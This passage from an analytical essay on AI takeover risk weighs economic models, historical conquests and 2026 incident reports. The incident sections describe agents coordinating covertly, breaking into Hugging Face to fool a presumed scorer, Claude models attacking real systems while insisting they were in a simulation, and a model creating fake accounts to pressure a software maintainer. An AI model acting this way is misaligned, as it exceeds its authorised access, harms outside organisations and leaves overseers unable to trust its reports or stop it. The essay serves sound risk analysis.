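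- People cannot impose credible punishments.
- They cannot escape to a rival AI.
- The AI is short-sighted.

This is a useful correction to the idea that power and bad goals are enough for catastrophe. But some outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe are very bad. A patient monopolist taxes people without their consent, and Thompson accepts that it might enslave them and provide healthcare and education only where these raise output. In Bales's terms this is domination, and probably disenfranchisement too. The model is an argument against expecting total plunder, and most of it already assumes that people have lost control.

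### Whether people would still have something to sell

Every case in the model also assumes that people produce something the AI wants. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 kilograms of zinc or 10 chip designs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 kilogram of zinc or almost no designs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a tenth of a design for each kilogram of zinc it makes, so it does better to design chips and buy zinc whenever a kilogram sells for less than that.

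This shows that some trade can benefit both sides, but not that people could live on what the AI would pay them. If the AI can build a machine that makes zinc, it won't pay a person more than the machine costs to run. People also need land, food and energy, which the AI might be able to use more productively itself.

In Thompson's example, *s* was 6 because people who had lost everything produced less. Suppose the AI instead takes the land and power stations along with the zinc, fills them with machines and gets 7.5 in each later period. By Thompson's inequality, skimming or taxing would then be the better choice only if δ were at least 2, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. Whenever *s* is greater than *T*, theft yields more however patient the AI is. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *T* is greater than *s*, which amounts to assuming that the AI can't profitably replace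 people.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its activities might harm them, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing from them.

In Bales's analysis, human usefulness gives an AI a reason to control people, while in Thompson's it gives an AI that already controls them a reason to keep them alive and productive. An AI beyond the Goldilocks zone would have neither reason, so people's safety would depend on whether it wanted the resources they use. The most dangerous AI in Thompson's framework may therefore be one that is patient, has broad goals and can run an economy by itself, even though patience counts as a protection under his three conditions.

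### Points at which people could intervene

Until machines can run an economy by themselves, an AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. Blake Richards and colleagues made this point in 2023, comparing people's importance to AI with that of oxygen-producing plants to people. It is part of a popular argument that humanity would pass several checkpoints before an AI could destroy it, and could stop at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints:

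- deciding whether to build superintelligent AI
- keeping control of the resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- denying it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat

Swoboda and colleagues think the last four are weak because they come after the AI exists. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and store backups in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

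These replies follow largely from the definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. An AI that is by definition far better than people at deception and hacking would naturally be hard for them to stop. The replies apply much less to the systems that come before superintelligence, which may be superhuman at programming but poor at long-range planning. People would have years of experience with such systems if progress were gradual, and much less if it were sudden.

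Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build superintelligence is more promising, but people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous. That is hard because new models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers still understand little of how they work. People also have to co-operate, and no leading laboratory joined when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

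The other checkpoints pose a similar co-operation problem, because no single body decides whether to automate the economy. Thousands of companies and agencies each decide whether to hand over one more task to AI, and any that refuses may lose business to one that accepts. Each can easily reverse its decision at first. Once it has dismissed the staff who did the work, reversal takes months or years, and switching the AI off may no longer be practical.

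## Evidence from history and society on intelligence and power

Thompson's model has to rely on assumptions about what an AI would gain from theft or trade. With historical cases, we can check whether more capable species, people or groups actually gained power over others. None of these cases involves AI, and what they imply for the conversion premise depends on what caused each outcome.

### Humans and other animals

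The most common comparison is between humans and other animals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), humans are the most intelligent animal and completely dominate the others whenever their interests conflict. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, for example, but people decide whether to cut down the forests chimpanzees live in. By analogy, AI more intelligent than people would decide what happens to them.

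The essay defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, much like the definition Patel criticised. Under that definition, human dominance can't also be evidence that intelligence leads to power. The comparison is informative only if intelligence means something like skill at reasoning.

The essay also contains an imaginary scale of intelligence, with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, a very unintelligent person at 400, an average person at 500 and Einstein at 750. The scale is meant to suggest how much room there is above the human level, but it also raises a problem for the conversion premise. Humans dominate chimpanzees completely, though only 50 points separate chimpanzees from the least intelligent person. The gap between the average person and Einstein is five times as large, yet Einstein had no such power over other people. If the scale is even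 roughly right, power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence, and something else must separate humans from chimpanzees.

Barak and Edelman think the more important difference is that humans are far better at passing on knowledge. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter. By their figures, the scientific revolution increased economic output about 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure a trillion-fold, even though people had much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

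Research on cultural learning supports this view. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, but much better on social ones, such as copying a solution someone had shown them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points to European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In the 1840s, all 129 men of John Franklin's expedition died in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit had raised families for centuries. The men were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they had not learned how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

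Individual brainpower still matters, because learning from others takes a capable brain. The disagreement is about how much of humanity's power comes from individual brainpower and how much from learning from others, and the implications for AI depend on the answer.

If individual brainpower explains human dominance, a single AI that reasoned much better than people might dominate them for the same reason. One brilliant machine is less worrying if the explanation is accumulated knowledge, but AI systems as a group may be more worrying. They start with much of what people have written down, and copies of a system can pool what they learn, at least during training. The explanation from accumulated knowledge therefore doesn't refute the argument, and it may even fit present AI systems better than the one based on brainpower.

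However, people can read what an AI discovers and use other AI systems to apply it, whereas chimpanzees cannot use human knowledge in this way. To gain the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees, AI systems would need to build up knowledge that people could not obtain or could not use. They might hide it, which would require the independence premise to be true, or it might become too complicated for anyone to follow.

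Barak and Edelman also borrow an idea from computer science. Once a system passes a certain threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Its limits then depend on its total resources, not on how clever each part is. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold, and that the loss-of-control scenario requires a second one, beyond which AI would be as different from people as people are from other animals. The analogy is a reason to doubt that another difference in kind will occur. But this equivalence between systems ignores speed. A pocket computer with enough memory could run any program a data centre can, though it might take a million years. And if total resources matter most, AI's are growing much faster than the human population.

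### The test scores of leaders

Differences in intelligence among people are much smaller than those between species, but researchers can measure them. Sweden has unusually good data because for decades its armed forces tested nearly all young men at 18 or 19. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. One score came from a written test of reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Another, for leadership, came from an interview in which a psychologist assessed traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

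Both scores run from 1 to 9. On the cognitive test, 5 is the middle and each point is half a standard deviation, so subtracting 5 from a group's score and dividing by 2 gives its approximate distance from the average in standard deviations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
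| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

On a normal distribution, a man 0.6 standard deviations above average scores higher than about 73 percent of men, and one 1.2 above scores higher than about 88 percent. So the people with the most power over others are clearly above average in intelligence but not the most intelligent group. Barak and Edelman cite these figures to argue against the idea of an unbeatable AI strategist.

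The same study contains evidence for the other side. Within politics, scores rise with rank. In a slightly different sample, men who stood for a local council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Members of parliament may not have more power than mayors, however, since many Swedes consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Politicians also scored well above their brothers, so family background explains only part of the pattern. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm.

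In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. About 17 percent of these heads came from the top 4 percent of men, which makes a man in that group about five times as likely as other men to run a large company, though most men in the group never do. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, personality and height, more than 100 times as many managers scored above the median large-company head without getting such a job during the seven years of the study. Personality predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did.

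### Whether ability levels off among top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied the wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent. Fortune (2023) reports that the researchers concluded that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

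Neighbouring Finland and Norway show a different pattern. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with similar Finnish data and found no plateau. Average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings range, and 29 percent of the men in the highest 1 percent of earners had the highest possible test score. The Finnish data cap the highest wages, which should have made a steep rise harder to see. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the same shape in both countries, with more than 350,000 men in each, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

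Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. Part of the reason may be that wages leave out much of what rich people earn. A company founder who lives on dividends, for example, may have a modest wage. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that cognitive ability predicts Swedish men's income from capital about three times as strongly as it predicts their earnings from work. Missing capital income can't be the whole explanation, though, because Terviö's data also leave out dividends.

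The plateau is therefore poor evidence for a general law that intelligence stops paying off. In all three countries, though, the highest earners average roughly one standard deviation above ordinary earners in ability, so a great many equally able men earn far less.

These data have serious limits as evidence about AI:

- The human range is narrow. The highest score on the Swedish test covers the top 4 percent of men, so it does not distinguish a bright doctor from a genius.
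- People choose their jobs, and jobs choose people in different ways. Medical schools select for high marks, while voters do not. Science Norway suggests that many of the most able people may not want to be chief executives. The doctors' scores don't show that doctors would make worse mayors, or that intelligence is of little use to a mayor.
- The tests measure reasoning at 18. They do not measure strategy, bluffing or political judgement, at which an AI might be better or worse than its reasoning suggests.
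- Sweden has strong courts and free elections. A brilliant mayor can't seize the country, however well he plans, so the data say little about what intelligence can achieve where such limits are weak.

### Conquest by small groups

Conquest is a better test of what happens when the usual limits on power fail. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases in which small European forces quickly defeated much larger powers. Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk and is not a historian, was responding to the view that a group can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined, either by starting with a great deal or by gaining power much faster than they do.

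| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico | Francisco Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technology | Guns, steel and horses, all new to the Aztecs | Guns, steel and horses, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, though some opponents had more guns |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, during the war | Already under way when he arrived | None that mattered |
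| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Allies gained from local conflicts |
| Result | Aztec capital captured after two years | Spanish control complete after 40 years | Several major ports captured within seven years |

The order of events in Mexico helps separate the causes of the conquest. Cortés landed in 1519, won battles against larger forces, gained local allies and took the emperor hostage in his own palace, all before smallpox arrived. Technology, nerve and diplomacy were enough to get him into the capital but not to keep him there. In 1520 the population rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night with heavy losses. Smallpox then spread through the region, and Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards. Even on the lower estimate of his allies' numbers, Spaniards made up little more than 1 percent of his army.

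Historians attribute much of the Spanish success to disease and native allies. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* challenges popular accounts of the conquest. SuperSummary's guide to the book lists epidemics first among his explanations, followed by the disunity of the native peoples. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Restall regards the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native groups, who pursued their own political aims on both sides. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a critical review in Times Higher Education, objects that earlier historians had already corrected many of the myths. That objection concerns the book's originality, not this explanation of the conquest.

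Kokotajlo puts more weight on experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. The Spaniards had practised conquest elsewhere, for instance in the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. They were good at judging which promises they could break and whom they could turn against each other. Their technical lead was also smaller than people often think. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

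After critics stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. The limit seems reasonable for Mexico and Peru. Peru had a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque succeeded without either, but he captured ports that ships could supply and defend, and never tried to conquer the empires behind them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates when he says Albuquerque had completed his plan by then. None of the three men conquered a large, united and healthy empire.

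Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But similar expeditions against other peoples failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Florida had no emperor to capture and no empire whose subjects wanted to overthrow it. The Aztecs and Incas may have been easier to conquer because whoever held the ruler could give orders to everyone else.

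Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might not need miraculous technology or a united group of machines. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might gradually become the real rulers. Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs gives this some support, because his allies fought for their own reasons and later found that the Spaniards had broken their treaties. It gives weaker support for a link between intelligence and power, because the Spaniards' advantages were weapons, experience, immunity and luck, and nothing suggests that they were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

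Defenders today would also have an advantage that the Incas lacked, because news of a failed AI takeover would spread around the world within hours. The Incas seem to have heard nothing of how Cortés captured the Aztec emperor, and 13 years later Pizarro did the same to theirs. Fast news would protect people only if the first serious takeover attempt failed or stayed limited.

### Firms and states

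People already live alongside large firms and states that process more information than any one person can. Barak and Edelman note that a group of people with computers can beat any individual at almost any intellectual task. They compare what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence to many processors working in parallel. Large firms and states have something like this collective superintelligence, but they lack a machine's speed.

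A firm's owners can dismiss its managers, its customers and staff can leave, and courts can fine it or break it up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining, and the company complied. These controls work because a firm depends on courts to protect its property, and on employees whom the police can arrest.

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its army of about 3,000 beat a much larger one, partly because the company had made a deal with an enemy commander. By 1765 the company was collecting Bengal's taxes, and by the early 1800s it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

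Slow communication made the East India Company hard to control, even for its own directors. A letter from London could take six months to reach India, so officials there could fight a war before the directors knew it had begun. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large territories despite the directors' objections to the cost, and the company kept most of the land after his recall. The people in charge of an AI would face a similar delay if it could act in seconds but they needed days to review its actions.

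The British Parliament started regulating the company in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. Indians did not regain their independence until 1947. The case also bears on the irreversibility premise, because it shows that a stronger power can bring a dangerous agent under control and keep what the agent took. If a government used its own AI to defeat a hostile one, most people might still not get their power back.

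States are harder to control than firms because states run the courts and the police. Elections help control them, and so does rulers' need for people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Dictators survive when enough soldiers and officials obey, and some, like Hitler, have lost power only when foreign armies defeated them.

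Governments also depend on people for money. Those that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to be less democratic, although researchers dispute how much oil is the cause. AI could weaken both kinds of dependence. A government with AI soldiers, officials and workers would need less consent from its citizens, even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### The limits of analogy

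A single case can refute a general rule. Cortés's conquest disproves the claim that a small group can never overthrow an empire, and the example of Sweden's doctors disproves the claim that the most intelligent people always rule. But neither case lets us estimate how likely an AI takeover is, because nobody can list all the relevant cases and count how often the more capable side won. People can also pick the cases that suit their view, such as the chimpanzees if they expect disaster or the mayors if they don't.

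A better method is to identify what caused the result in each case and ask whether AI would have the same advantage. A powerful AI would probably share Cortés's ability to divide his enemies, since rival countries and companies would have reasons to accept its help. It would share his immunity to smallpox only in the loose sense that it could survive a pandemic and might exploit one. It would share his independence least, because once ashore he could feed and arm his men with local help, while an AI needs chips and electricity that people control.

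AI also combines speed, broad knowledge and the ability to be copied in a way no earlier agent has. But unlike the Aztecs facing Cortés, AI's owners can test it thousands of times before they release it and retrain it if they dislike the results. No precedent shows whether the differences that favour AI would matter more than those that favour people.

Animal breeding is a more hopeful comparison. People have selected dogs for obedience over thousands of years, much as developers train AI systems to follow instructions. But dogs don't understand what their breeders are selecting for, and an AI that understood what its developers were training it to do could behave well until it no longer had to.

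## What incidents and everyday use show about human control

Until 2026, most evidence on whether AI systems would defy their developers came from laboratory tests. In July of that year, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they did it. This case and several smaller ones bear directly on the independence and irreversibility premises. In these cases, an AI may have been opposing people, pursuing a task recklessly, or running in a badly sealed test. Only opposition to people fully fits the independence premise.

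### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to share.

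The agents only wanted to pass their exercises. Some exercises were impossible because their designers had made a mistake, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

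METR had an AI system classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as also having a broader interest in obtaining shared computers or passwords. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, they fit the instrumental convergence thesis, since the agents sought resources even though their goal was only to pass a test.

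Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that thought it was an intended part of the exercise. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI customers' data was unaffected.

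The agents knowingly worked together against their developers' wishes, so the case gives some support to both parts of the independence premise. But their behavior is best described as reckless pursuit of a task. They were after a passing score and used the power they gained only to pursue it. They often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

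Poor containment made the break-in possible. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, argues that the break-in was more about containment than about the attacker, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. McKerchar wrote this before METR had described how the agents organised themselves. Better barriers might well have prevented the attack, but they would not have changed what the agents were willing to do once they found a gap.

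### How long it took people to stop the agents

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another to ask for files |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents that are using a message board, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
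| 4–6 July | Agents overload an internal service. OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it, takes it offline and puts new protections in place |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it starts to contain them |

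Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and containment in July. During the attack, the agents went from reading Hugging Face's private files to running their own programs on its servers in about 11 hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days later. The East India Company's directors had to wait for ships to bring news, but OpenAI had the records on its own computers and nobody there had understood what they meant.

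Once people noticed, stopping the agents was fairly easy. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face then cancelled the remaining agents' access. Some waited for it to return. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI reports that they compromised more of those systems after 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated the model that had done most of the damage.

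The irreversibility premise has two parts, that people may not notice in time and that they cannot withdraw what the AI depends on. The case supports the first part, at least when monitoring is poor. It is evidence against the second, because OpenAI ran the agents on its own machines and could turn them off.

METR's account has gaps. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the week ending 13 July. They could not experiment on the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

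### Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests gave it access. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows.

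| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
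| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and made it clearer that the target was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 responded better, and was much less likely to continue when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

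Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It found no concealment, no co-operation between copies and no goals beyond the exercises. The incidents therefore show models recklessly pursuing a task in a badly contained test, and don't show opposition to people. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to an investigation by METR.

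Nobody stopped these attacks while they were happening. The Opus 4.6 attack took place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. An AI can therefore mislead its overseers without planning to, by giving them the same bad reasons it relied on itself.

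In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the exercises told Claude to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. But running many copies of an AI can turn a rare failure into a frequent one. If an AI did something similar in one task out of a million, copies that together completed 10 million tasks a day would do it about ten times a day.

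### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test in which the usual safeguards were off. The institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Because the access was deliberate, a wrongly configured test can't explain what happened. The institute says no harm resulted.

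When the institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a model opposing people, because the model tried to manipulate someone who stood in its way. But it seems to have treated the maintainer as an obstacle to the exercise, and there is no sign that it was seeking power over anyone beyond that. The institute running the model could end the test, but the maintainer could not.

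Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer or better at recognising tests, and the replays can't show which.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.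 They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had limited capabilities. They were good enough at hacking to enter a well-known company's systems but poor at working out whether they needed to. Hundreds of them worked for days to get around a check that did not exist. They also made overconfident predictions about when their machines would restart, and some changed their plans as a result.

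A safety argument based on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as the models improve, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So if the compute and data premises hold, METR's main reason for reassurance, the models' limited capabilities, will gradually disappear.

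### Whether copies act as one

The independence premise also requires enough AI systems to act together. Bostrom expected identical copies with a shared goal to avoid the usual human quarrels, and the agents at OpenAI partly confirmed this. They often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, which METR suggests may have been because they were copies of the same or similar models. They shared discoveries freely, and METR didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work.

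Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gain information for the group. But they were giving up little, because recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Another agent abandoned an experiment that would have helped the others, because running it might have spoiled the agent's own result.

The agents also quarrelled and made mistakes. Some overwrote shared work after others had asked them to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, the agents began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. Human organisations have similar problems, and the agents developed rules for dealing with them within five days.

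They had an unusually good reason to co-operate, since they all wanted to fool the same scorer and one success would have helped all of them. Agents that work for different people may not share a goal like this. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations in which people share limited resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everybody. This is some evidence that copies don't automatically put a common interest ahead of their separate assignments. The same rivalry that makes a united takeover harder can also lead agents to damage the resources their users share.

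Groups of agents can be dangerous through neglect as well as co-operation. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinator publish safety rules. The results suggest that people can make a team safer by organising it better, provided that they know it exists. People may not know about a team that agents form themselves, as happened at OpenAI.

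Grace's comparison with corporations left open whether copies would report one another. In the Hugging Face case, METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. If 700 people had joined such a plan, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.99<sup>700</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. Copies are not independent, because they probably share the same dispositions. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to reach a person. Giving them one might help, but they didn't look for one.

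### Chips, electricity and money

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the machines. People also control the supply of new machines, and recent events show that they can restrict it.

Chinese developers have used advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. The sources have an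 interest in the policy, but their forecast suggests that a government can slow a developer on another continent by controlling chips.

Local voters can withhold land and electricity from data centres. On 3 November, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres and sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The votes show that people can refuse a powerful industry what it needs when the harms are visible and local. They are not evidence that people would act to keep AI under control, because opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company can still build elsewhere, and existing data centres keep running.

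The largest sites are also impossible to hide. At the 1,700 watts per H100-equivalent worked out earlier, Amazon's data centre in Indiana would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. And developers rely on investors and customers for money.

All this makes it easier to slow the development of new AI than to stop an AI already running. Someone must also decide to cut off its electricity, and that person may lose by doing so. The staff on call at OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, but advised against doing so. Thompson's condition for a credible threat is that people lose less by punishing an AI than by tolerating it. This was easy to meet for a test, but would be much harder for a system that ran hospitals and banks.

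### Models that nobody can recall

Control over data centres matters less once developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI could deactivate its internal model because it held the weights. The developer of a downloadable model can't deactivate the copies other people have downloaded, and anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that in early December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. If that gap stays the same, cyber abilities that appeared in leading models in July 2026 will be available for download by about February 2027. Downloadable models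 may take longer to match OpenAI's unreleased internal model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The steep fall in the cost of running models also makes them harder to control. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which inspectors could find easily. But a finished model that fits on a server with eight chips would need only about 14 kilowatts, at 1,700 watts a chip, and inspectors would struggle to find every such server.

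Chip controls still have some effect because they can delay the next downloadable model. If Moonshot did have to wait a year between releases, the three-month gap would probably grow. A single server also runs few copies, so an AI would still need a great many chips to run the workforce in Karnofsky's scenario, and those would be harder to hide. Downloadable models also help defenders such as hospitals and small companies, which can use them to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

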